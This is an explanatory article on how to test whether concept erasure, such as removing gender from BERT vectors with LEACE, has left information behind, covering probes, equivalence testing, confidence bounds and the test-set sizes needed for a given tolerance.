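# Sample Sizes for Bounding the Concept Information Left After Erasure

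## What does a near-chance probe score after erasure measure?

Concept erasure methods edit a machine-learning model's internal representations so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute, called the concept, from them. The concept might be the gender of the person a text describes or the presence of a chest tube in an X-ray. Researchers use erasure for fairness, for example to keep a hiring tool from relying on gender, and for interpretability, to see how a model behaves without access to a concept. They usually check the result by training a new classifier on the edited representations and comparing its score with chance. A score near chance is weaker evidence of erasure than it looks, and how weak depends largely on the number of test examples.

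### Gender in short biographies

A representation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model computes from an input and passes to its next step. A standard test case is gender in vectors that encode short biographies. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies of people in 28 occupations from web pages. They took each person's gender from the pronouns, a binary label that they call a simplification. Their sample entry introduces a registered nurse, then mentions where she graduated and her years of experience in weight-loss surgery. A classifier must predict the occupation from everything after the first sentence. The classifiers tended to do worse on whichever gender was rarer in an occupation. Deleting first names and gendered pronouns reduced these gaps but did not eliminate them, because the rest of the text still contains hints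 about gender.

Erasure edits the vectors a model computes from text, rather than the text itself. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) took one vector for each of the biographies from the last layer of BERT, a language model. An *eraser* is a transformation, fitted on labelled examples, that is meant to remove a concept from such vectors. Their eraser, also called LEACE, finds the direction that accounts for the average difference between women's and men's vectors, allowing for how the vectors vary in general, and subtracts each vector's component along it. A *probe* is a classifier trained on the erased vectors to predict the concept. After erasure, logistic regression probes predicted gender only at chance level. A classifier for profession still reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with 79.3% on the original vectors.

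### What linear guardedness guarantees

The LEACE eraser comes with a proof about *linear guardedness*, which is defined using linear predictors and convex losses. A linear predictor takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and adds a constant. A convex loss is a penalty for bad predictions whose curve never bends downwards, such as squared error or the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises. Vectors are linearly guarded for gender if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which gives the same answer for every biography. A linear predictor therefore cannot lower its expected loss below that baseline by using guarded vectors.

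Belrose and colleagues proved that this condition is equivalent to equal class means. The average vector of the women's biographies must be the same as the average vector of the men's:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{woman}] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{man}].$$

The first half of the proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average score for women equals its score for the women's mean vector, and likewise for men. With a convex loss, spreading scores out around their average can't reduce the expected loss. So if the two mean vectors are equal, the average scores are equal too, and the predictor can do no better than a constant predictor that gives everyone that average score. The second half shows that if no linear predictor beats the best constant predictor on cross-entropy, the mean vectors must be equal.

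The guarantee is exact but covers only linear predictors. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used an earlier linear eraser to remove gender from word vectors, and a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the same erased vectors still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. This did not surprise them, since the method targets only linear classifiers.

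It also concerns the distribution, or in practice the sample, on which the eraser was fitted. The eraser makes the means equal in that sample, but a small difference can remain on new biographies because the sample means are only estimates. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, therefore defined guardedness of a distribution and "empirical" guardedness of a finite dataset separately, and left precise bounds for the empirical kind to future work. Nonlinear erasers have a similar gap. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives its guarantee for representations that are fully independent of the concept in the whole population, and acknowledges that training on finite data may not achieve this independence.

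He, Li and colleagues (2026) show both limits in one experiment in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They used LEACE to erase facial attributes from vectors that four image models had computed from celebrity photographs. They scored their probes by AUC, a ranking measure (defined below) on which 0.5 is chance. Linear probes trained and scored on the data used to fit the eraser got exactly 0.5 in every case. On new faces, linear (logistic) probes reached 0.538 to 0.554 on average, depending on the image model, while neural-network probes reached 0.863 to 0.903.

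The last limit is that accuracy is not a convex loss, so a linear classifier can beat chance even when the two groups have equal means. Suppose the erased vector is a single number, and half the biographies are men's. Every man has the value 0. Of the women, 80% have the value −1 and 20% have the value 4, so their mean is also 0 and the vectors are linearly guarded. Yet the rule "woman if below −0.5" labels every man and 80% of the women correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because minimising cross-entropy on these data leads to a constant prediction. *Null It Out* defines guarding by comparing the accuracy of linear classifiers with a majority guess, and by that definition these vectors would not count as guarded.

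### Accuracy, its baseline, and AUC

Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe labels correctly, and it means little without a baseline. The natural baseline is the best constant guess, which always names the more common class. For example, of the 19,237 chest X-rays in a collection that He and colleagues also studied, 1,423 show a chest tube. Always answering "no tube" is right for 92.6% of them, so a probe with 92% accuracy on those images does worse than the constant guess. *Excess accuracy* is the probe's true accuracy minus the accuracy of the best constant guess, written as a proportion, so 0.01 is one percentage point. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) reports this difference, measured on the test set, as "leakage".

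Most probes produce a score for each example before they produce a label, for instance an estimated probability that the biography is a woman's. *AUC*, short for area under the (receiver operating characteristic) curve, measures how well those scores rank the examples. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr[s_+ > s_-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s_+ = s_-].$$

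Suppose two women have scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and two men have scores of 0.5 and 0.4. Of the four woman–man pairs, the woman has the higher score in two, the man in one, and one is a tie. Counting the tie as half, the AUC is 2.5/4, or 0.625. Scores unrelated to gender give an AUC of 0.5, and *excess AUC* is the AUC minus 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it requires no cut-off, and chance stays at 0.5 however rare the concept is.

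Linear guardedness does not determine AUC either, as He and colleagues point out. In the single-number example above, suppose a probe for "woman" scores each person by the negative of their value. A random woman then scores higher than a random man 80% of the time, so the AUC is 0.8 even though the class means are equal.

### Four jobs for labelled examples

An erasure test uses labelled examples to fit the eraser, train the probe, select the probe, and test it. Selection covers any choice among candidates, such as which type of classifier to use or when to stop training. A *held-out test set* consists of labelled examples used only for testing.

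Testing an eraser requires separate data for fitting the eraser, training the probe, validation and testing, but the usual split has only three parts. De-Arteaga and colleagues, for example, divided their biographies into 258,370 for training, 39,635 for validation and 99,335 for testing, which suits an occupation classifier. An evaluator testing an eraser on this split may be tempted to use the same training data for both the eraser and the probe.

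With a LEACE-type eraser and a logistic regression probe, it is a serious mistake to train the probe on the same sample used to fit the eraser. Erasure makes the class means exactly equal in that sample, so a probe trained to the optimum on it learns to give every example the same score, as He and colleagues note. It also gives that score to every new biography, so its AUC on a held-out test set is 0.5 whatever the vectors still contain, however large the test set is. He and colleagues avoided this by fitting the eraser on one part of the data, training probes on a second, selecting them on a third and scoring them on a fourth, which gave held-out linear scores of 0.538 to 0.554.

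Selection can also happen on the test set. Avitan and colleagues fit their erasers on training data, use validation data only to decide when to stop training probes, and report scores on test data. But many of the erasers they compare work in steps, and for these they report the step with the smallest test-set leakage among those that do acceptably little damage to other information. Each leakage figure contains some random error. Picking the figure closest to zero favours steps whose error moved it in that direction, so the reported figure will tend to be nearer to chance than the same step's figure would be on fresh data.

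### Three scores that are easy to confuse

Three different quantities can go by the name of "the probe's accuracy after erasure", and the same distinctions apply to AUC.

- The *observed score* is the share of this particular test set that the probe labelled correctly.
- The *true score* is the probability that this same probe, with its weights fixed, labels a new example correctly.
- The *best attainable score* is the highest true score that any probe could reach on the erased vectors.

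People who erase a concept mostly care about the best attainable score, but they have only an observed score. Test-set statistics directly connect the observed score to the true score, not to the best attainable one.

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) treats each test example as the toss of a biased coin, where the bias is the classifier's true error rate. The number of errors then follows a binomial distribution, so one can calculate which true error rates are plausible given the observed count. For example, if a classifier makes 38 errors on 100 test examples, the exact calculation puts its true error rate between 0.30 and 0.47 with 90% confidence. The method works for any classifier and any distribution of examples, provided that the test examples are independent draws and that whoever chose the classifier had not seen them.

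This calculation covers only the probe that was tested. The best score any probe could reach is at least as high as this probe's true score, so the test set gives a lower limit on that best score, and a probe that clearly beats chance shows that some information is left. The test set gives no upper limit when a probe fails, because a different probe may succeed. *Null It Out* reports scores of 49.3% and 85.0% from different probes on the same erased vectors. Bounding the scores of all probes at once requires further assumptions about which probes are allowed.

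Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, found the same gap without training a stronger probe. They erased gender bias from BERT's word vectors with another linear method, and a linear probe's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 48.7%. But words with a strong gender bias still tended to have similarly biased words as their nearest neighbours, with a correlation of 0.638 before the edit and 0.601 after. A score slightly below one half also doesn't indicate especially thorough erasure, because if 48.7% were the probe's true accuracy on a balanced task, reversing its answers would give 51.3%.

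In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish between equal means in a sample, the failure of one fitted probe, the failure of every linear classifier, and full statistical independence. They treat a failed probe as evidence about the stated procedure only. Avitan and colleagues similarly describe their own results as measurements under a fixed probe protocol.

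A probe's observed score can differ from its true score by several percentage points through chance alone. Suppose an evaluator draws 400 test biographies from a population that is half women and half men, and the probe has no information about gender. Each answer is right with probability one half, so the expected number of correct answers is 200, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. About one time in twenty, the probe will get more than 216 right and score above 54%. With 200 examples, the corresponding threshold is 56%. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, a study of brain recordings, gives the same threshold for 200 trials.

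Luck can just as easily hide concept information that remains after erasure. A probe whose true accuracy is 54% will score at or below chance, getting 200 or fewer of the 400 right, in about 6% of such draws.

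## What must a test show before the leftover counts as bounded?

Before testing a claim that an eraser leaves little of a concept behind, an evaluator must set a *tolerance*, δ, which is the largest excess they will accept. With δ = 0.03 on a balanced test set, for example, the claim is that the probe's true accuracy is below 53%, so the test results must rule out every accuracy of 53% or more. A score that does not differ significantly from chance may not rule these out.

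### Two tests of the same score

Suppose a probe labels 52% of a balanced test set correctly. In the usual significance test, the null hypothesis is that the probe is only guessing. The evaluator rejects it if a guessing probe would score this high less than 5% of the time. In an *equivalence test*, the null hypothesis is that the probe's excess is at least δ. The evaluator rejects it, and concludes that the excess is smaller than δ, if a probe with an excess of exactly δ would score this low less than 5% of the time. In either test, failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that it is true. With very few examples, an evaluator will rarely reject either null hypothesis, so almost any eraser can "pass" the usual test.

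With 500 test examples, a score of 52% means 260 correct answers. A probe that guesses at random would get at least that many about 20% of the time, so the score is not significantly above chance. But a probe with a true accuracy of 55% would get 260 or fewer about 10% of the time, which is too often for the evaluator to rule out a true accuracy 5 points above chance.

With 50,000 examples, the same score means 26,000 correct answers. This is significantly above chance, because a guessing probe would almost never do so well. But a probe with a true accuracy of 53% would get 26,000 or fewer only about four times in a million, so the evaluator can rule out an excess of 3 points over chance. Someone who only checked whether the score was significantly above chance would report that erasure succeeded with 500 examples and failed with 50,000, even though the larger test gives much stronger evidence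 that the excess is below 3 points.

The same mistake is common in other fields. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and nearly all of them based the claim on a nonsignificant result. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) still call this mistake one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

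### The upper confidence bound

An equivalence test gives a yes-or-no answer for one value of δ. An *upper confidence bound* gives the answer for every δ at once. It is a value, computed from the test data, that lies below the true excess in at most a stated share of repetitions, usually 5%. For a balanced test set with n examples, observed accuracy p̂ and observed excess ê = p̂ − 0.5, a good approximation is

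$$U = \hat e + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the score. U will be too low 5% of the time, because that is how often an estimate with a normal distribution falls more than 1.645 standard errors below the true value.

At 52% accuracy on 500 examples, the standard error is 0.022 and U is 0.057. With the same accuracy on 50,000 examples, they fall to 0.0022 and 0.024. The evaluator can reject "the excess is at least δ" whenever U is below the tolerance δ, so they can use a tolerance of 6 points but not 5 with the smaller test, and 3 points but not 2 with the larger one.

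### Scores below chance

An upper bound on a probe's excess accuracy over chance can miss leftover information when the probe scores below chance. Suppose a probe gets 44% of 5,000 balanced examples right. The upper bound on its excess is −0.048, which is below any tolerance, but reversing its answers would make 56% of them right.

A claim about the information left in the vectors also needs a lower bound, because a probe that scores below chance can be reversed. If the claim is only that this probe, used as trained, gains less than δ, the upper bound is enough. Reversal may not help accuracy when the classes are imbalanced. For example, reversing a probe that is 92% accurate on the chest-tube X-rays gives 8% accuracy. With AUC, reversal works however rare the concept is, so an AUC of 0.45 becomes 0.55.

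A below-chance score can also come from a mistake in splitting the data. Suppose an evaluator fits a LEACE-type eraser on the probe's training and test examples together, which makes the class means equal over the whole collection. If the women's vectors lie slightly to one side of the men's in the training examples, they must lie to the other side in the test examples. The probe then learns a rule that tends to be wrong on the test set, and the reversed rule may not work on new biographies.

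To rule out a large excess in either direction, the evaluator needs to show that the excess lies between −δ and δ. The standard method is the *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, described it for drug regulators who had to decide whether two formulations deliver the same average amount of a drug to the blood. For a probe, the evaluator tests "the excess is at least δ" and "the excess is at most −δ", each at the 5% level, and concludes equivalence only after rejecting both. Running two tests doesn't raise the error rate above 5%, because the true excess cannot lie beyond both limits, so at most one of the rejections can be false.

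The procedure is equivalent to checking that a 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed excess. Its upper end is below δ exactly when the evaluator can reject "at least δ", and its lower end is above −δ exactly when the evaluator can reject "at most −δ". It is a 90% interval because it misses the true value 5% of the time on each side. Schuirmann calls the test procedure and the interval check "operationally identical". Requiring a 95% interval to fit inside the limits would mean running each test at 2.5%.

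Lakens points out that the usual test and the equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. Here they are for a tolerance of 3 points, along with the below-chance probe:

| Score on balanced examples | Significantly different from chance? | 90% interval for the excess | Shown to lie within ±0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of 500 | No | −0.017 to 0.057 | No |
| 50.2% of 5,000 | No | −0.010 to 0.014 | Yes |
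| 52% of 50,000 | Yes | 0.016 to 0.024 | Yes |
| 54% of 5,000 | Yes | 0.028 to 0.052 | No |
| 44% of 5,000 | Yes | −0.072 to −0.048 | No |

The 500-example result is simply inconclusive.

### Why a power calculation is not enough

Schuirmann wrote the 1987 paper largely to show why drug researchers should stop relying on a decent sample size to repair the usual test, as they had before TOST. An evaluator taking much the same approach would check the test's *power*, which is the probability that a test reaches its conclusion when that conclusion is true. If the test had at least 80% power to detect an excess of δ, the evaluator would treat a nonsignificant score as evidence that the excess is smaller.

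One problem with this rule is that a test with exactly 80% power against an excess of δ will miss it 20% of the time, and each miss counts as a success. Schuirmann calculated that the worst-case rate of wrongly declaring equivalence was 6.0% in a small drug study and 9.6% in a larger one, and that it approaches 20% as studies grow.

The rule can also fail an eraser because the test was more precise. Suppose δ is 0.05 and a probe scores 52.5% on 1,000 balanced examples. The score is not significant, and the power to detect 5 points is about 89%, so the eraser passes. Yet the upper bound is 0.051, so an excess of 5 points is still possible. The same score on 10,000 examples is significant, so the eraser fails, although the upper bound has dropped to 0.033. An equivalence test correctly fails the eraser on 1,000 examples and passes it on 10,000.

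### Choosing the tolerance

The best basis for δ is the harm a leftover of that size could do. Schuirmann said the limits should be set by experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics, "not by the statistician!" Tomek and colleagues likewise tie them to the consequences of acting on a result. Regulators of generic drugs conventionally require the 90% interval for the ratio of the two drugs' average levels to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Concept erasure has no such convention, but arithmetic can connect δ to a practical harm. On a balanced test set, excess accuracy is half the gap between how often the probe answers "woman" for women and how often it does so for men. An excess of 0.03 is therefore a gap of 6 percentage points. If an employer wants a yes-or-no decision based on the erased vectors to favour neither gender by more than 2 percentage points, the matching tolerance is 0.01. The test covers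 only the probe's answers, though, not the employer's own system.

A tolerance fixed in advance can still be too loose. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) describes two trials of ximelagatran, a drug for preventing strokes. Both met their preset margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and similar events. US regulators later refused approval because they judged the margin too generous and were worried about liver damage. The paper recommends that someone other than the researchers set the margin, since researchers have an incentive to choose an easy one. People testing an eraser they designed have the same incentive.

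Some researchers instead base the margin on the noise of the evaluation. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, which is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human annotators, and also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares neural-network probes with linear ones across ten models and allows a difference of 0.03 in a correlation measure, twice an empirical tolerance of 0.015 for variation between layers. He and colleagues also use noise to set their margin for erasure tests, which they derive from randomly permuted labels. Noise is a sensible guide to which differences an evaluation can resolve, but it offers little guidance on which differences are harmless, because a noisier evaluation would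 justify a larger leftover.

The amount of available data can also determine the margin. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have enough data to study. With a balanced test set of 500, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of passing TOST when the true excess is zero would need a tolerance of about 6.5 points. This approach lets people with little data set lenient tolerances. Lakens replies that a very wide margin at least makes the study's weakness plain, but adds that it can't show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone else.

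### Margins read off the data

If nobody fixed a tolerance beforehand, an evaluator can still report the smallest one that would have passed. Zhao, Caffo and Ewen (2019), in *B-Value and Empirical Equivalence Bound*, call this number the B-value. It is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. For 52% accuracy on 500 examples, the B-value is 0.057, or 5.7 points, which is good enough for a reader who cares only about leaks of 10 points or more.

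Calling this a passed equivalence test is a problem because, as Campbell and Gustafson note, a margin set just outside the interval passes every time, whatever the true effect. The procedure therefore no longer limits false declarations of equivalence. They also cite the statistician Tie-Hua Ng's argument that if researchers test many margins and claim the narrowest that passes, an identical second study has only about an even chance of confirming it.

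They argue that the margin must be independent of the data, and that choosing it early is only one way to ensure this. When the makers of an inhaled insulin failed to specify a margin, a US regulator applied the standard one for insulins and accepted the result. European guidance allows researchers whose interval fits comfortably inside a preset margin to claim the narrower range, but they may not widen the margin after seeing that the interval doesn't fit.

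Zhang and Yang (2026) follow this reasoning in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a study of language models that score research proposals. They tested whether giving older and newer versions of the same models identical facts about a proposal would close the gap between their scores. Doing so changed the gap by only 0.060 standard deviations, and the data ruled out effects of 0.143 or more. Because they took that margin from their own results, Zhang and Yang call it an "exclusion bound" and say it is not a declaration of equivalence. In another experiment, with 33 proposals, the bound was 0.427 standard deviations. They tell readers to treat that result as inconclusive, since an effect just under the bound could still matter.

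Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that a data-dependent bound is more useful than a test at a fixed margin. The bound exceeds the true effect with the stated probability, so if the harm from a leak rises with its size, a decision maker can use the bound to limit that harm. Reporting a pass at a fixed δ is right only when all that matters is whether the leak is above or below δ. Koobs and Koning think such cases are uncommon because people struggle to justify any particular δ.

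The dispute is mostly about wording and use, because Campbell and Gustafson also accept reporting the interval when no margin was set in advance. If an erasure paper set no margin and its probe scores 52% on 500 examples, it can state with 95% confidence that the probe's excess accuracy is below 0.057, but it cannot present 0.057 as a standard that the eraser met.

The confidence level must not depend on the data either. At 90% confidence, the upper bound for those 500 examples falls to 0.049, so an evaluator who switched levels after seeing the score could claim to have excluded 5 points. Koobs and Koning warn that choosing the level this way breaks the ordinary guarantee, and they construct different bounds that allow it.

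### An audit of compressed language models

Claims that a leftover is negligible resemble claims that a compressed language model is "near-lossless", which developers often make because benchmark accuracy barely changes. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 public comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. In about 71% of them, the data showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 percentage points.

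Singh calculates how many benchmark items a developer needs to show equivalence within a margin m. Both models answer the same items, so an item where both are right or both are wrong contributes nothing to the difference in accuracy. The noise comes from the share of items d on which exactly one model is right. If the models' true accuracies are equal, the required number is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2.$$

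The 1.645 sets the 5% error rate and the 0.842 is meant to give 80% power. In the median comparison, the models disagreed on 12% of items. At that rate, a margin of 1 point requires 7,420 items, 2 points requires 1,855 and 3 points requires 825. If the true accuracies differ, the developer needs more items. These counts don't apply to erasure, where the evaluator compares one probe with a fixed chance level.

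The formula also underestimates the required sample somewhat. A value of 0.842 gives each one-sided test 80% power, but the chance of passing both is only about 60%. Lakens's formula for TOST replaces 0.842 with 1.282, which would raise the requirement from 1,855 items to about 2,570.

Singh then audited published claims that a compressed model matches its original, using a preregistered margin of 2 points. None of the 16 eligible sources had stated its own margin. Five reported too little for the calculation or used an unsuitable measure. Of the other 11, only the paper on the compression method GPTQ had too few items, with 1,838 of the required 2,010. Even that result is uncertain, because no source reported the disagreement rate d and Singh had to estimate it from similar comparisons. If the rate were 11.9% instead of the estimated 13.0%, the paper would have had enough items. Lakens's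 formula would make every requirement about 39% higher, so more sources might have too few items.

Singh had published a count of four, reached by treating the largest accuracy change each source reported as that source's own margin. Singh withdrew the count after ten days because those changes were evaluation results, and no source had adopted them as a tolerance.

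## Why does the test set grow with the inverse square of the tolerance?

The random error in a probe's score shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples. An evaluator needs four times as many examples to halve the error and a hundred times as many to cut it to a tenth. Ruling out a smaller excess requires a proportionally smaller error, so the test set grows as 1/δ².

### The calculation for one probe

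Suppose an evaluator tests one trained probe on n independent examples from a population that is half positive and half negative. If the probe's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its observed accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, p(1 − p), is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.2475 at p = 0.55, so the standard error is about 0.5/√n for any probe near chance.

Now suppose the probe's true excess is zero. The upper confidence bound is the observed excess plus 1.645 standard errors, so the evaluator can rule out δ only if the observed excess is at least 1.645 standard errors below it. Luck pushes the observed excess above zero about half the time, but in 80% of draws it stays below 0.842 standard errors. For an 80% chance of success, δ must leave room for both amounts:

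$$\delta = (1.645+0.842)\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 0.25}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{1.55}{\delta^2}.$$

For a tolerance of 0.05, this comes to 618 examples. The evaluator can then rule out an excess of 5 points if the probe gets 319 or fewer right (51.6%). A guessing probe scores that low about 80% of the time, and a probe with a true accuracy of 55% does so about 5% of the time.

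The evaluator needs more examples to show that the excess lies between −δ and δ, because the two one-sided tests must share the 20% risk of failure. As in Lakens's formula, 1.282 replaces 0.842, and n becomes about 2.14/δ².

| Tolerance δ | Examples needed to show that the excess is below δ | Examples needed to show that it lies within ±δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 620 | 860 |
| 0.02 | 3,900 | 5,400 |
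| 0.01 | 15,500 | 21,400 |
| 0.005 | 62,000 | 86,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.5 million | 2.1 million |

Stricter error rates increase the constant, but the required test set still grows as 1/δ². Lowering the chance of wrongly ruling out δ from 5% to 1% raises the one-sided requirement from 1.55/δ² to 2.51/δ². Keeping that chance at 5% but raising power from 80% to 95% gives 2.71/δ².

Measuring accuracy to a given precision takes the most test cases when the accuracy is near chance. In *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2013) calculated how many test cases a classifier needs for a 95% interval of a chosen width. An interval 10 percentage points wide takes 141 cases if the classifier is right 90% of the time, but about 380 if it is right half the time. But a near-chance probe is easier to plan for, because its variance hardly changes between 50% and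 55% accuracy. The 90% classifier, by contrast, needs 153 cases rather than 141 if its accuracy turns out to be 89%.

### Detecting an excess costs the same as excluding it

The usual significance test needs almost the same number of examples. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) analysed a test of whether two collections of data come from the same distribution. They train a classifier to tell the collections apart and test whether its held-out accuracy is above 50%. A probe for gender does the same with women's and men's vectors.

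Their formula for the power of this test implies that detecting an excess of 0.05 with 80% power takes about 616 examples. Excluding that excess when nothing is left takes about 614. The numbers differ slightly because the variance is lower at 55% accuracy than at 50%, and the difference becomes negligible as δ shrinks.

An evaluator who already has a test set can use the formula in reverse to find the *smallest detectable excess*, which is the smallest excess the test would detect with a stated power. At 80% power, it is about 1.24/√n, or 0.124 for 100 examples, 0.039 for 1,000 and 0.012 for 10,000. A test set too small to exclude an excess of δ with reasonable power is therefore also too small to detect one reliably.

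### When some of the concept is left

The table assumes that the probe's true excess is zero, but a fitted eraser usually leaves a little for a probe to find in new data. If the true excess is e, the random error has to fit into the gap between e and δ, and the requirement becomes

$$n \approx \frac{1.55}{(\delta - e)^2}.$$

Ruling out an excess of 0.02 takes about 3,900 examples if the true excess is zero, 15,500 if it is 0.01, and 62,000 if it is 0.015. If the true excess equals the tolerance of 0.02, the probe passes only 5% of the time, as it should, regardless of the number of examples.

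An evaluator who plans for zero excess therefore runs a high risk of an inconclusive result. With 3,900 examples and a tolerance of 0.02, the chance of success is 80% if nothing is left, 59% if half a percentage point is left and 34% if a full point is left. The upper bound is still valid when the test fails, but the evaluator may have labelled 3,900 examples without being able to support the claim.

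The two-sided test needs almost no extra examples in this situation. If the true excess is 0.01 and the limits are ±0.02, the upper limit is 0.01 away and the lower limit is 0.03 away. A test set large enough to exclude the upper limit will almost always exclude the lower one too, so about 15,500 examples are enough for either the one-sided or the two-sided test.

To choose n, the evaluator needs at least a rough value for e, which validation data can supply before anyone labels the test set. Beleites and colleagues recommend a similar two-stage plan for classifiers in general, using a first round of testing to estimate performance for a more careful calculation.

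### Why a cleverer test cannot escape the rate

So far the evaluator has only counted right answers. A more sophisticated test of the same kind of answers would still need on the order of 1/δ² of them, because each answer gives very little evidence about a small excess.

If δ = 0.01, a probe with this excess answers correctly with probability 0.51, compared with 0.50 for a guessing probe. A right answer is therefore 1.02 times as likely from the probe with the excess, and a wrong answer is 0.98 times as likely. Factors from independent answers multiply, so their logarithms add. The natural logarithms are +0.0198 and −0.0202. A guessing probe gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers on average, so these nearly cancel, averaging −0.0002 per answer.

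That average, with its sign reversed, is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two cases. It measures how much evidence one observation provides on average for the true case over the false one, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For a small excess it is close to

$$\text{KL}(0.5 \,\|\, 0.5+\delta) = -\tfrac12\ln(1-4\delta^2) \approx 2\delta^2.$$

Halving δ halves the distance of each answer's two factors from 1. It also makes the right and wrong answers cancel more completely. Together, these effects reduce the average evidence per answer to a quarter.

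A test's verdict can't contain more evidence than the answers it comes from. Suppose the test must pass a guessing probe with probability 0.8 and a probe with an excess of δ with probability at most 0.05. The divergence between those two sets of verdicts is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.05}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.95}\approx 1.91\text{ nats}.$$

Each of the n answers contributes 2δ² nats, so n must be at least 0.95/δ². For δ = 0.01, any such test needs at least 9,500 examples, however it uses the sequence of right and wrong answers.

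Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves a version of this result for a coin that is either fair or slightly biased. A rule that identifies the coin correctly 99% of the time in both cases needs more than 1/(16δ²) flips, where δ is the bias. The proof uses loose inequalities, so this bound is far below the number of flips actually needed, but it holds for every possible decision rule. The reasoning also applies when the true excess e is not zero. Each answer then provides about 2(δ − e)² nats of evidence, so any test needs more answers as e approaches δ.

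The 1.55/δ² in the table is still above this minimum of 0.95/δ², and no other test can close the gap if the evaluator fixes the number of examples in advance. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about choosing between two hypotheses, implies that counting right answers and applying a cut-off is already the most powerful test with its error rate.

A *sequential* test, which may stop as soon as the answers are clear enough, can use fewer observations on average. The proof in *DP-SPRT* (2025), a paper on privacy-preserving sequential tests, uses the same divergence inequality with the average number of observations in place of n. For a guessing probe, the average therefore cannot fall below 0.95/δ², a saving of at most 38%. A test that continues until it excludes δ, instead of failing to do so 20% of the time, needs more observations. A limit in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as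 an exact information ledger* (2026) implies an average of at least ln(20)/(2δ²), or about 1.5/δ², at a 5% error rate.

Stopping early saves more samples when the evaluator demands very low error rates in both directions. *Sequential algorithms for testing identity and closeness of distributions* (Fawzi, Garivier and colleagues, 2022) compares fixed-size and sequential tests for deciding whether a coin is fair or has a bias above δ. If the chance of a mistake must be at most η either way, a fixed-size test needs about 2 ln(1/η)/δ² flips when η is very small. A sequential test needs an average of about 0.5 ln(1/η)/δ², a quarter as many, when the coin is fair. It stops even sooner if the bias is well above δ. But Fawzi and colleagues also proved that stopping early improves the worst case by at most a constant factor, so the number of flips needed still grows as 1/δ².

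A sequential test needs a stopping rule that accounts for repeated checks. An evaluator who recomputes the ordinary upper bound after every batch and stops the first time it drops below δ will wrongly exclude δ more than 5% of the time. Stopping early saves nothing if the labels already exist.

These limits apply only to right-or-wrong answers. A probe's scores contain more detail, and a test that uses them may need fewer examples. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) studied the loss from using accuracy alone when two groups' vectors follow normal distributions with a known spread. A test based on a standard linear classifier's accuracy achieved the best possible rate, but its power in simulations stayed somewhat below the theoretical best. Discarding the detail can therefore make a test less efficient by a constant factor.

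### Normal, exact and Hoeffding bounds

The multiplier 1.645 comes from treating the binomial distribution of right answers as normal. Langford recommends an exact method instead, which finds the highest true accuracy at which a score at or below the observed one would still occur 5% of the time.

A simpler alternative is the Hoeffding bound. At 95% confidence it is

$$U = \hat e + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}} \approx \hat e + \frac{1.22}{\sqrt n}.$$

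The normal bound adds about 0.82/√n to the score of a near-chance probe. For 52% accuracy on 500 examples, the upper bound on the excess over chance is 0.057 with the normal method, 0.058 with the exact method and 0.075 with Hoeffding's.

Because of this extra width, an evaluator using the Hoeffding bound needs about 2.7/δ² examples, instead of 1.55/δ², to exclude δ with 80% power when no concept information is left. For a tolerance of 0.01, that is 27,000 examples rather than 15,500. But the Hoeffding bound is valid at every sample size and also covers scores between 0 and 1, such as partial credit. For plain accuracy it has little advantage, because software can compute the exact bound instantly.

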